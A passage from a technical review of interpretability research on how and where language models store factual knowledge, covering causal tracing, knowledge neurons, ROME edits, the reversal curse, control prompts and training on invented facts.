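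The interventions depend on it less. Zeroing the neurons for both facts made 64% to 92% of correct two-step answers wrong, compared with 4% to 26% for random neurons. The neurons therefore matter in the new context, which is evidence against a strict version of query localisation. The results may differ from Chen and colleagues' partly because this study used more than five wordings to locate each fact.

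Amplifying the neurons corrected 31% to 38% of wrong answers, and the researchers attribute more than a third of reasoning errors to failed recall. But the word that completes the second fact is also the answer to the whole question, so amplifying neurons that promote that word could correct the answer without improving recall.

### Causal traces that peak at different layers

Causal tracing can also give different locations for different wordings. Benz and colleagues traced two facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and recorded the layer with the strongest effect:

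| Prompt | Answer | Peak layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | Seattle | 14 |

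This is a problem for anyone who uses tracing to choose a single layer to edit. It is weaker evidence about where facts are stored, because these are selected examples from a demonstration of a software tool. Benz and colleagues note that the results tended to fall in the same region of the model, and that firm conclusions would need a deeper investigation.

Some of the prompts also differ in meaning. "The most iconic structure in" is about fame as well as location, and "France" or "Europe" would be a sensible answer. The two prompts ending in "downtown" may reveal part of the answer. "Seattle" was among the ten most likely tokens by layer 2 or 3 for those prompts, but not for the third Space Needle prompt, and Benz and colleagues suspect a direct association between "downtown" and "Seattle".

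Single-layer peaks are also noisy, because when several neighbouring layers have similar effects, a small fluctuation can change which one has the largest. Zhang and Nanda found only a weak peak when they restored one feed-forward layer at a time in this model. All six peaks would fit inside a single ten-layer window, the size Meng and colleagues used for their main feed-forward results.

The position of the subject may explain some of the movement. The three prompts that begin with the subject peak at layers 16, 18 and 20, and the three with other words before it peak at 12, 14 and 14. Six selected prompts can't establish a pattern, but one is plausible because, in a left-to-right model, the vector at "Tower" can reflect "You can find the". The model may therefore process the subject differently even if it gets "Paris" from the same weights.

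### The current year

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompts more widely, comparing two tasks in OLMo2-7B. The declarative task asks for the current year directly. In the associative task, the model continues "In 1960 there" and the same phrase with other years, and the year at which it switches from "was" to "is" or "will" is taken as its answer. After instruction tuning, models gave answers within a year of their training cutoff on both tasks.

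For the declarative task, the researchers used four prompts. Two were questions about today's date and the current year, and two were labels for the model to complete, such as "Date today:". They made ten versions of each prompt by putting different worked examples in front of it. Then they disabled attention or feed-forward blocks at one token, five layers at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for its predicted year changed.

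The important locations were fairly stable across the ten versions of a prompt, but no layer range or token position was consistently important across the four prompts. The first token often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because these models attend heavily to the first token of any text.

The associative task had a much clearer location. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that, at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22, a single direction in the residual stream controlled the tense of the next verb. Swapping the value along this direction between two prompts changed the tense to match. Disabling blocks also pointed to the same layers and token.

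The contrast is partly due to how the tests were designed. The search for this direction used many years but only one template, while the declarative test used four templates. The associative prompts also always contain a year, which provides an obvious starting point for recall. A closer comparison would locate the associative mechanism using several templates.

Weight edits in the smaller OLMo2-1B also changed the answer on one task with little effect on the other. Edits aimed at verb tense moved the associative year to within six years of all eight targets, while the declarative answer stayed at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the declarative answer reached every target but left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. This is consistent with separate mechanisms, but ROME edits the model for a particular subject, here the current year, and the prompt "In 1960 there" doesn't mention that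 subject. The edit might therefore fail to carry over to that prompt regardless of where the model stores the information.

### The same fact in different tasks

Changing the task may affect the location differently from rewording a sentence. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested the same facts with open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions and statements to verify, among other tasks. For each combination of fact and task, they trained a mask to select a small set of neurons and attention heads. The training rewarded sets that the model needed for that combination but not for the same fact in other tasks or for other facts in the same task.

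Elhelo and colleagues used masks to select the parts of a model involved in each task. They trained each mask on five wordings and tested it on two others. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the parts selected for one task lowered accuracy on that task by 29% to 89%, and on everything else by at most 8%. The selected parts therefore carry over to new wordings within a task. The researchers conclude that models encode facts separately for different tasks.

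However, the method is designed to find task-specific parts and penalises any that tasks share. A multiple-choice question requires the model to match an answer to an option, and removing the parts that do this for "French" could cause a wrong answer even if all tasks retrieve the fact from the same place. Searching for a set of parts whose removal makes the model fail every task would directly test whether the tasks share a location for the fact.

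The evidence from training doesn't have this problem. If tasks shared a store, a model that had learned a fact for one task should be able to use it in any other task it could already do. OLMo-3-7B failed to do this in 47.9% of the testable combinations. But the model may still have to learn how to retrieve a stored fact for each task, so this is stronger evidence against shared access than against shared storage.

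### A fair rewording test

For a fair test, the model should first give the answer about the same probability under each wording. Phrasing can change this probability enormously, as Fouilhé and colleagues found when prompts contained a false statement, and *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that some forms of request fail to retrieve a learned fact. If "Dublin" has a probability of 95% under one wording and 20% under another, causal tracing has much less probability to restore under the second. Dividing by the total effect only partly corrects for this, so it's better to match the wordings on probability first and also report logit differences.

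Researchers should also align positions by comparing the prompts at the last subject token and keeping the number of words before the subject the same. Otherwise a change in location may only reflect the subject's position in the prompt. Putting the same neutral sentence in front of every prompt would also keep the subject away from the first token.

Most importantly, they need to compare variation across wordings with variation across facts. The overlaps below are invented to show what different explanations predict:

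| Prompts compared | The fact determines the location | The wording determines it | The method selects similar neurons for everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same fact and wording, different neutral sentence in front | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Same fact, different wording | 70% | 20% | 75% |
| Different fact, same wording | 20% | 70% | 75% |

The first row shows how much the result varies when nothing relevant has changed. The third row is needed because a 75% overlap across wordings would look like strong support for storage even if the method selected the same neurons for any fact. This is a risk because Balogh found neurons in GPT-2 Small that ranked highly for nearly every fact tested.

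In their main results, Chen and colleagues compare wordings of the same fact but give no matching figure for different facts. Benz and colleagues' traces provide limited evidence on this. The average peak is at layer 16 for the Eiffel Tower and about layer 15 for the Space Needle, a smaller difference than rewording produced. But they also mention a trace for Elon Musk's birthplace that points to layer 7, well outside the range for either landmark.

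Studies of other tasks show how much these baselines matter. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined prompts that ask a model to rate text. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, circuits found before and after rewording the instruction shared 74.9% of their connections. Random circuits shared less than 5%, but circuits from two halves of the same data shared only 65% to 70%, so the rewording made no detectable difference to the circuit.

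Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found the opposite for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. The templates fell into two groups, and their circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. In models trained to use fewer weights, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but in one comparison the overlap between different tasks rose by a similar amount. Greater overlap between templates therefore does not by itself show that a model has developed a single mechanism for the task.

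Partial overlap between reworded prompts is also common. In *Query Circuits* (2025), the circuits for paraphrases of one query had about 500 connections each and shared 66. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two prompting styles shared 73% of the attention heads that represent the task, but different knowledge-retrieval tasks also shared many of these heads.

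None of these four studies measures where a model stores individual facts, so they can't replace the missing comparison for Ireland and Dublin. Even if the neurons overlapped heavily across wordings and little across facts, they might only promote the word "Dublin" without storing the fact that it is the capital of Ireland.

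## Control prompts: grammar, guesses and name-based heuristics

Control prompts test whether a method gives its "fact" result only when the model has to recall a fact. Niu and colleagues ran attribution scores, causal tracing and ROME on sentences that require only grammar. A second research team used only factual prompts but separated out those that a model could answer by guessing. The grammar results are weaker evidence against fact storage than they first appear, and the results on guessing partly support fact storage.

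### A singular neuron and a plural neuron

A model must recognise that "horses" is plural to complete "Carl cures ___ horses" with "those" rather than "that", but it needs no facts about Carl. Niu and colleagues took 1,000 such sentences from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one word determines whether the grammar is correct. They extracted 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those", and put each one into all 1,000 sentences to vary the context. They then applied Dai and colleagues' attribution procedure and thresholds to BERT-base.

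One neuron in the tenth of BERT's 12 layers passed for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Another, in the eleventh layer, passed for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that", but for no plural combinations. The appendix gives the two percentages as 88% and 81%.

Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words that the search hadn't used, such as "several" and "both". It also made "scattered" less likely, although that word can grammatically precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". "Scattered" occurs more often before plural nouns, so the researchers conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

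The intervention rarely changed BERT's choice between the correct and the incorrect word. Across four sets of sentences, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points. In the plotted example, the probability of "this" rose on average by a factor of 4.2 and that of "these" fell by a factor of 2.2, so the ratio of "these" to "this" fell by a factor of about nine. A change of that size could alter the choice only where "these" had been less than about nine times as likely as "this".

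Niu and colleagues argue that if the change in probability measures how much knowledge a neuron holds, an effect this small means the knowledge isn't there. That conclusion is too strong, because BERT may hold the same information in several neurons. But the result shows that a neuron can pass the attribution procedure and change probabilities severalfold while having little influence on the answer.

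The appendix also covers BLiMP sentences in which the missing word is the noun, as in "Craig explored that grocery ___". The rule is the same, but for these sentences the researchers list 34 singular and 27 plural neurons in BERT, and neither of the two neurons above is among them. The "plural neuron" therefore seems to help BERT predict the word before a plural noun, not to represent plurality in every sentence that depends on it.

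### A faulty method or a general one

Facts and grammar looked alike in BERT in other ways. Most of the neurons for both were in the top layers. The researchers also calculated how similar the attribution scores were from prompt to prompt, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (proportional). Grammar scored 0.55 to 0.67, within the range of 0.21 to 0.87 for ParaRel's relations.

The similarity was weaker in GPT-2, where grammar scored 0.15 to 0.24, below the lowest-scoring relation (0.27). LLaMA-2 was more like BERT, with 0.24 to 0.48 for grammar and 0.16 to 0.80 for facts.

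Niu and colleagues suggest that models may use the same mechanism for facts and grammar, which they count against the idea that the neurons store facts. But the attribution procedure works for any target word, so on grammar prompts it ought to find neurons that help with grammar. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used other interventions and also found neurons in Pythia-1B that control subject-verb agreement. Such neurons evidently exist, so finding them isn't a mistake.

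A small set of high-scoring neurons in the top layers can't by itself be a sign of stored facts, as the original argument assumed, because prompts without any facts produce one too. It would be much more damaging to that argument if the neurons for Ireland's capital were the same ones that lead the model to produce "those". The researchers don't test whether switching off the neurons for a fact also impairs grammar, or the reverse.

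Similar layers are also not enough evidence that grammar and factual recall share a mechanism. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, searched five models for the circuits behind ten tasks. Five tasks tested linguistic form, such as grammar, and five tested uses of language, such as reasoning and world knowledge. Circuits from the two groups overlapped little, but so did the circuits for different form tasks. However, when the researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks, it did better on those from its own group. These results are some evidence against a single mechanism for grammar and facts, but they don't support the existence of one compact grammar module.

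### Causal traces for grammar

Niu and colleagues also repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing in GPT-2 XL with prompts such as "The key to the cabinets", where the model has to choose "is" over "are". With factual prompts, the tracing had shown two sites, an early one dominated by feed-forward layers and a late one dominated by attention. With grammatical prompts, these sites were no longer clearly distinct. For subject-verb agreement, feed-forward layers had their strongest effect in layers 30 to 35, later than attention, which peaked at around layer 25.

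They take this as a sign that the division of labour is unstable. But Meng and colleagues proposed that the early site is where the model recalls properties of the subject, and completing "The key to the cabinets" doesn't require any such recall. If Meng and colleagues are right, the early site should be missing for this prompt, so on this point the control supports their account.

The traces for facts are a more serious challenge because many individual ones, including an example from Meng and colleagues' own paper, also lacked two distinct sites. On average, prompts about birthplaces did show two sites, with a weaker feed-forward effect at the late one.

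However, the average effects for birthplaces peaked at less than 0.0002 percentage points, whereas Meng and colleagues had found an average effect of 8.7 percentage points. GPT-2 XL must have given most of the correct birthplaces almost no probability, so there was probably little recall to trace. The average effects for subject-verb agreement were about as small.

### Edits that don't carry over

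The third test concerned ROME. If an edit changes what a model knows, it should also change statements that follow from the new fact. Niu and colleagues tested two kinds:

- Synonyms. They changed Anaxagoras's field of work from philosophy to linguistics, then checked whether "Anaxagoras is a famous" made "linguist" more likely than "philosopher".
- Reversal. They changed the capital of Canada to Rome, then checked whether "Rome is the capital of" made "Canada" more likely than "Italy". They also ran the test the other way round, changing "Ottawa is the capital of" to "Italy" and then asking for the capital of Italy.

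| Edited relation | Test | GPT-2 XL: edit succeeded | GPT-2 XL: carried over | LLaMA-2-7B: edit succeeded | LLaMA-2-7B: carried over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field of work | Synonym | 99.8% | 52.4% | 100% | 58.4% |
| Capital of | Reversal | 96.4% | 23.7% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Capital | Reversal | 99.8% | 25.2% | 100% | 33.6% |

The synonym result is a fair criticism of ROME. The subject is the same in both prompts, so the edit should take effect in both. But ROME optimised the layer's output to produce the word "linguistics", and in nearly half of cases this wasn't enough to produce "linguist". The edit seems to have installed a preference for a word more than a fact about a person. Some of these failures may not be errors, since a philosopher who moves into linguistics can still be a famous philosopher.

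Reversal is harder to interpret. Rome is already the capital of Italy, and an edit that makes it the capital of Canada doesn't imply that it is no longer Italy's. "Rome is the capital of Italy" would still be true, if odd, so it isn't necessarily a wrong output. This objection is weaker when the edit makes Ottawa the capital of Italy, because a country normally has only one capital and Ottawa should replace Rome. But the two versions have almost identical scores, so the ambiguity can't be the main reason for the failures. In both versions, the edit competes with a fact that the model has learned very well.

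### The reversal curse

Models that nobody has edited fail at reversal too. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". There were 30 facts in each direction, with 30 paraphrases of each. The largest version of GPT-3 did as follows on new wordings:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
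| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the question reversed the order, the correct name was no more likely than a random one. These facts were invented, so no previously learned fact could interfere. With real facts, GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but named the celebrity from the parent in only 33%. The same models could easily reverse a fact when the prompt contained it.

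A failed reversal doesn't distinguish a ROME edit from a fact learned in training. A key-value memory would also produce this failure. If a layer maps the key for Ireland to a value that promotes "Dublin", it need not map the key for Dublin to "Ireland". Berglund and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, in which training on "A is B" changes the representation of A but not that of B. The failure doesn't show which layer holds the association, though Niu and colleagues could still argue that an association which works in only one direction shouldn't be called knowledge. Most language models of the time failed that standard for ordinary facts.

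A direct comparison of editing methods helps to separate the competing fact from the failure to reverse. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, used edits whose reversed version has a single answer, and counted a success only if the model put the new answer first. They compared ROME with a method that leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt, along with worked examples:

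| Model | ROME, original direction | ROME, reversed | New fact in the prompt, reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.0% | 3.6% | 38.1% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 99.8% | 0.3% | 54.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 98.7% | 0.2% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.1% | 0.3% | 48.2% |

Even when given the new fact, the models reversed it only about half the time, and most of LLaMA-3's failures repeated the original answer. Competition from the old fact therefore lowers scores, but it doesn't explain scores near zero. Xu and colleagues also found that most editing methods didn't raise the probability of the new reversed answer in LLaMA-3 at all. A strong competing answer could keep the new answer from ranking first, but it shouldn't keep the new answer's probability from rising.

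Later work suggests that the reversal curse depends on how researchers train and query a model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced the problem by also training on reversed text. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) cites evidence that models which fail an open question can pass a multiple-choice version. Calderon and colleagues found the same in much newer models, so the fact may be stored but hard to retrieve in the reverse direction. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), reversal failures persist even in diffusion models, which attend in both directions,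 and an edit fitted to one key may not activate when the query is reversed.

### Correct answers that may be guesses

Grammar prompts differ from factual ones in many ways, so a closer control is a prompt that asks for a fact but which the model answers without recalling it. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, first looked for such prompts in the CounterFact data. GPT-2 XL answers 1,209 of the CounterFact prompts correctly, and Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues had both treated those answers as recall.

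The researchers applied two checks based on the template and name biases found earlier in BERT. They replaced the subject with a generic word such as "He" or "It" and flagged the answer if it was still among the model's ten most likely tokens. For people, they also asked which city or country the name is common in, and flagged answers that appeared in the top ten there. These checks flagged 510 prompts, 335 for the template, 155 for the name and 20 for both. Separately, they found 365 prompts about subjects with few Wikipedia page views in 2019, which GPT-2 XL is unlikely to have memorised. Combining the two measures gives:

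| Popularity of the subject | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1,000 views | 338 | 478 |
| Below 1,000 views | 172 | 193 |

The other 28 prompts have no popularity score. Only the 478 popular, unflagged prompts, or about 40% of the total, are good candidates for real recall.

A flag shows only that the model could have guessed. The top-ten criterion is also lenient, and the name check flagged the large majority of the prompts it could test. If GPT-2 XL had memorised none of the unpopular facts, it must have answered all of them by some kind of guess, yet the table shows that the checks flagged only 47% of them, compared with 41% of the popular ones. Either the checks miss many guesses or popularity is a poor guide to what the model has memorised. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters let some guesses through.

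The flags are still informative, since adding noise to the subject lowered the answer's probability less when the template check had flagged the prompt (a correlation of −0.41). Noise made the answer more likely for 22 prompts, 18 of which had a template flag. Eight prompts contained "not", as in "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", with "medicine" as the correct answer.

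### Four kinds of prediction

The researchers then built new datasets, called PRISM, for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They sorted predictions by three criteria. Does the prompt call for a fact? Is the prediction confident, meaning that it stays among the top three for at least five paraphrases? And could it come from a heuristic, such as the form of a name? This gives four scenarios:

| Scenario | Selection | Example from GPT-2 XL |
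| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences cut off before an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
| Guesswork | Little-known real subjects, with a prediction that reaches the top three for only one wording | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" |
| Heuristics | Invented subjects, with a confident prediction that exactly one filter flags | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" |
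| Exact recall | Popular subjects, with a confident and correct prediction that no filter flags | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

The filters are the two checks above and a third that flags any overlap between the words of the subject and the answer. The method is meant to collect clear examples of each scenario, not to classify every prompt.

Causal tracing gave a different pattern for each scenario. Only exact recall had the clear peak in the middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token that Meng and colleagues had reported. For generic text and guesswork, the late layers at the last token mattered most, and for heuristics no single position stood out. The Llama 2 models led to the same conclusions.

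Next, the researchers traced a mixture of 330 exact-recall prompts, 340 heuristic ones and 330 guesses. The mid-layer peak reappeared, even though 67% of the prompts belonged to scenarios that lack it. A large effect in exact recall can produce this result on its own. For example, if restoring the early site recovers 40% of the lost probability for exact recall and 4% for everything else, the average for the mixture is 0.33 × 40% + 0.67 × 4%, or about 16%. This looks like a moderate effect on all prompts, although neither group has an effect of that size. Meng and colleagues reported their results without dividing by the total effect, which gives exact recall even more weight because its answers tend to start with higher probabilities.

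This supports Meng and colleagues' original finding in one respect. The early peak is strongest where recall is most likely, and this evidence suggests that guesses did not produce it. But it also means that researchers can't tell from an average how the model answered any particular prompt, or what share of the prompts involved recall.

The results are also relevant to Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons, which are mostly in the top layers at the position of the answer. In GPT-2 XL, late feed-forward layers at that position matter most when the model is guessing or writing ordinary text. BERT, which Dai and colleagues studied, may work differently, but they don't describe removing guesses from their data.

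### Blocking attention in each scenario

Saynova and colleagues also repeated Geva and colleagues' test of blocking attention from the last token over nine layers of GPT-2 XL. The figures are approximate relative falls in the prediction's probability:

| Prompts | Subject blocked | Other tokens blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | Almost none | 20% |
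| Generic text | 7% | 50% |
| CounterFact (Geva and colleagues) | 60% | 45% |

Geva and colleagues' 60% lies between the figures for exact recall and guesswork, as one would expect if their prompts mixed the two. For exact recall, the model relies more on the subject and less on the rest of the prompt than their average suggests.

Nearly all the PRISM prompts begin with the subject, so part of the effect on them could again come from blocking the first token. But blocking the first token can't account for the 80%, because the same intervention had very little effect on generic text and heuristics.

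The heuristics result is strange. If the model answers "Japan" because Hideyoshi is a Japanese name, blocking the name should make that answer noticeably less likely. But the probability fell only slightly for predictions based on names, and it rose for those based on the template. The researchers say this needs more analysis. One possibility is that information about the name had already reached later tokens, which the last token could still attend to.

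### Limits of the sorting

Popularity is only a proxy for memorisation, because a model can learn an obscure fact from a single page and fail to learn one about a famous person. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL is also small, since its 1,322 prompts cover only 191 different facts.

The invented names are a bigger difficulty. They guarantee that the model can't have memorised the answer, but also that it has never seen the subject. The exact recall set differs from the heuristics set in both respects, so sorting the prompts doesn't settle whether the early site recalls the fact or only recognises the subject. A better control would use the same famous subjects in sentences that can be completed without recalling a fact, such as "Thomas Ong walked into the".

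The results also depend on prediction confidence. The main plots use high-probability predictions. When the researchers repeated the tracing with low-probability predictions from the same sets, the last token had larger effects. Some of the difference between recall and guessing may therefore reflect differences in confidence, which the paraphrase criterion only partly controls for.

### When the fact is in the prompt

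Another control keeps the question about a subject but supplies the answer in the prompt. In an appendix to *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026), Jumle gave two small Qwen models the prompt "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" and had them complete "Your dog's name is". Jumle then ran the same prompt with "Rocky" in place of "Pepper" and copied single internal states from the first run into the second to see which ones restored the preference for "Pepper".

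Copying the state at "dog" in the question recovered 0% of the difference at every layer, while copying the state at the name's position recovered 100%, except in the late layers. In the one model where the test was possible, blocking attention from the answer to "dog" also had no effect, but blocking attention to "Pepper" in the last few layers removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt. The model apparently reads the name from where the prompt states it, without first copying it to the subject.

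A question about a subject's property therefore doesn't automatically make the subject's position important, which gives some support to linking the early site to facts in the weights. But the comparison with Meng and colleagues' experiment is loose, because they damaged the subject itself, whereas here "dog" is the same in both runs and only the name changes. The experiment shows that the subject's position holds no copy of the name, but it can't show whether the model needs that position to determine which name to retrieve. It also covers only seven facts.

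## Models trained on invented facts

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers did not control the models' training text, so it was hard to tell a missing fact from a failure of recall. Researchers can separate the two by inventing facts and choosing how often and in what words they appear in the training text.

### Memorised biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gives the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city in six sentences. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on these texts, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about one half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. The training data included the second group's biographies but no questions about them.

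With one biography per person, the models memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail more than 99% of the time. Yet they answered only 9.7% of the new questions correctly. Larger models and longer training didn't help. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the six details from the models' last-layer vectors at various points in a biography. For the model trained on one biography per person, accuracy on the employer was only about 2% until the token just before the employer's name, where it rose to almost 100%. For the model trained on five varied biographies per person, a classifier could almost always identify the employer before any of the six details had appeared. The first model had apparently learned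 to continue a particular text, in which this birth date and this university lead to this employer, while the second had linked the employer to the person's name.

In the first model, a localisation study that used the original text as its prompt would find components that influence the answer. These components would store a memory of the passage, but not a link between the person and the employer that other prompts could use.

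A model's accuracy on questions about one person also depends on its training data about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on one biography for each person in a group, with the sentences shuffled, and it answered 4.4% of the questions about them correctly. Accuracy on this group rose to 86.8% when they kept its biographies the same but added five varied biographies for each of 100,000 "celebrities" and fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities.

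They also trained a model like BERT. It did well on details made up of one word or several independent words, such as a birth date, but poorly on most others. A gap in "Bellevue, WA" is easy to fill from the other half of the phrase, so training did little to make the model link the city to the person. This problem may not affect Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons much, because most facts in this line of work come from LAMA, which has only single-token answers.

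In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) found a milder version of the wording effect in more realistic training. They resumed training OLMo, an open model with up to 7 billion parameters, and inserted passages about fictional entities into its normal data. After the model had seen a passage, the probability of the right completion rose more for sentences copied from the passage than for paraphrases of them. This gap almost disappeared when the model saw the passage worded differently each time.

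Models can sometimes use facts they have memorised in a single wording. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first memorised facts with an artificial key token in place of a meaningful prompt. After fine-tuning on meaningful prompts for some of the facts, they could answer such prompts about the rest. In one experiment, the fine-tuning used only 50 facts and ten prompts per relation. More rote repetition beforehand improved the results. These results may differ from those with the biographies because the model could use several earlier sentences in a biography to predict the answer, while a bare fact offers little besides the subject and the key token.

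### Learning a fact and learning to answer a request

In the biography experiments, changing the wording also changes how the model learns the facts. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, by Jang, Kim and Lee, separates these two effects by training in two stages. Most of its experiments train Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, on invented countries and capitals.

In the first stage, one copy of the model learned 1,000 facts as plain statements ("The capital of A is B."). Another copy learned the same facts in five forms, including questions, instructions and entries such as "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as plain statements. Any difference in how they answer prompts about the new facts must therefore come from the first stage. The researchers tested 300 of these facts and averaged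 the results over eight training runs:

| Prompt about a new fact | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

The two models learned the new facts about equally well (first row), and the researchers found no detectable difference in the probability of the right answer. But on the list-style prompt in the last row, which neither model had seen in that exact form in training, one model always failed and the other almost always succeeded. The failing model still scored 0.0% after four times as much training on the new facts.

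The first stage doesn't need to contain true facts about capitals. The average score on the last two prompts was 1.2% after training on statements alone, 68.1% when the first stage paired every country with the wrong capital, and 94.4% when it covered currencies. The model had learned how to respond to a kind of request and could apply that skill to facts it learned later. The skill was narrow, since the score on "X's capital is" improved only to 16.5%.

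The end of the prompt mattered most. Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised the statement-only model's accuracy from 0.0% to 94.8%, so the researchers looked at the residual stream vector at the last token before the answer.

### Switching an answer on and off

They ran the statement-only model on the list-style prompt and replaced this vector with one from another prompt, after the first four of the model's 24 layers. The table shows how often the model then gave the right capital:

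| Vector copied into the list-style run | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.0% |
| From "The capital of X is", same country | 96.3% |
| From "The capital of X is", different country | 95.1% |
| From a prompt about a currency | 94.6% |
| From "The weather today is" | 73.4% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.0% |

The swap also worked in reverse. Copying the vector from the list-style prompt into the run on the plain statement lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

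The third row shows that the last token's vector does not yet contain the capital at this depth, although by the usual reasoning of activation patching, the second row would be excellent evidence that it does. A vector from a prompt about another country can't contain the capital of X, and if it already contained that other country's capital, the model should have given the wrong answer. The copied vector must put the model in a state in which its later layers retrieve the capital. Most of that state comes from ending the prompt with "is", since even a sentence about the weather supplies it. Two layers later, the weather vector restored only 1.8% of the answers, while one from another country still restored 70.1%.

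An intervention can therefore switch an answer on or off without changing the place where the model stores the fact. Intervening on a single neuron could have the same effect, for example if that neuron helps the model treat "is" as a request for an answer. When rewording a prompt changes which locations a test identifies, some of those locations may be such neurons rather than separate copies of the fact.

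Copying a state from a prompt about a different fact is a good control for this problem. The expert that Lu and colleagues studied in Qwen3 passed this control, because copying its output from a prompt about another fact had almost no effect.

Replacing the vector at the country's name, however, restored nothing at any of the layers tested. Both prompts name the same country, so the swap replaces one representation of it with another that is probably almost as good. The model may therefore still store information about the country there. Meng and colleagues ran a different test, in which they damaged the subject's representation.

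The researchers also trained the model on the same plain statements while shifting the last token's vector towards the vectors produced by other request forms. Afterwards, with no intervention, the model answered "The capital of X:" correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% when trained without the shift and 10.0% when trained with a random one. This suggests that the key under which the model learns a fact includes the kind of request as well as the subject. If so, a feed-forward layer could hold the fact in one place and still fail to return it when the request changes.

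These experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and each new fact appeared about eleven times in a short round of fine-tuning. Facts that appear in many contexts over months of training may be much easier to retrieve. Earlier exposure to the form of a request also matters. Without the special first stage, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of the list-style prompts, while Llama-3.2-1B answered 4.8%. The experiments show that such failures can occur, but they do not measure how often these explain failures in large models.

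### Swapping weights

When a model is trained on invented facts, researchers also have its weights from before and after it learned them. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) used both sets to test weights more directly. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 invented facts about which actors appeared together in which films. They then ran the original model on a prompt but switched to the fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens or in chosen components. Unlike patching an activation, which overwrites what earlier layers have computed, switching weights keeps those results and changes only the next computation.

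Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some cases one of the two places was enough, so the model can either add the new information at the name or retrieve it just before answering.

To look at the second route more closely, Nief and colleagues started from a model that had learned to complete this kind of sentence but had not learned the tested facts in the direction the prompt required. In Gemma and Llama 3, it was enough to add the new feed-forward weights and the new weights of the matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs, both at the last token in the last quarter of the layers. Adding the feed-forward weights alone did noticeably worse.

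This is better evidence for feed-forward storage than a successful ROME edit, because ordinary training determined which weights changed. But it also points to a role for attention weights, and the late route was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, the models used in much of the localisation work. Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five tokens. Facts added by fine-tuning may also be stored in different places from those learned in the original training.

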